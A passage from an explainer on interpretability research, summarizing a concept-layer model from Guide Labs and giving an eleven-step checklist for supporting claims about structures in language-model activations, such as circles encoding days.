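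Madsen and colleagues argue that these problems can't be fully solved after training, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for such edits. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a layer of named concepts built into its calculations from the start. They work for Guide Labs, which develops models of this kind, and their approach doesn't help with existing models. They acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about something else, such as gender. But their requirement that edits stay within conditions covered in training is sensible for any model, and in practice it means keeping edited values within the range seen in real activations.

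### From a first picture to a supported claim

1. Name the behaviour that the structure is supposed to help with, and check that the model can do it. GPT-2's circles of days would fail here.
2. Check the pattern in the original vectors, on new inputs and with a different kind of picture. Compare it with shuffled labels or a matched random process.
3. Fit a probe and test it on held-out data. Vary related quantities separately, so that the probe can't confuse them, as with characters so far and characters remaining.
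4. Find the layers and tokens where the model does the calculation. A circle at one token may have no role in a sum that the model computes at another.
5. Before intervening, write down which outputs should change, in which direction and by how much, and which should stay the same.
6. Remove the structure by setting it to its average. Compare the damage with the effect of removing another subspace that holds a similar amount of variance.
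7. Replace one value with another and check that the output follows the prediction. Then replace the whole activation, which should have at least as large an effect.
8. Compare the edited activations with real ones, and keep to the curve if the data lie on one. If the effect appears only at extreme strengths or close to the output, treat it as weak evidence.
9. Test the main rival explanation directly, as Feucht and colleagues did by swapping activations between months and sums.
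10. Use the proposed mechanism to predict the model's response to an unusual input, like the "@@" in the line-break study, and run that input without editing anything.
11. Limit the claim to the model, layers and inputs tested, and say what the structure does. "The position on the circle is enough to specify the day in the question" is a supported claim about Mistral 7B, whereas "Mistral calculates with a circle" would need further tests.
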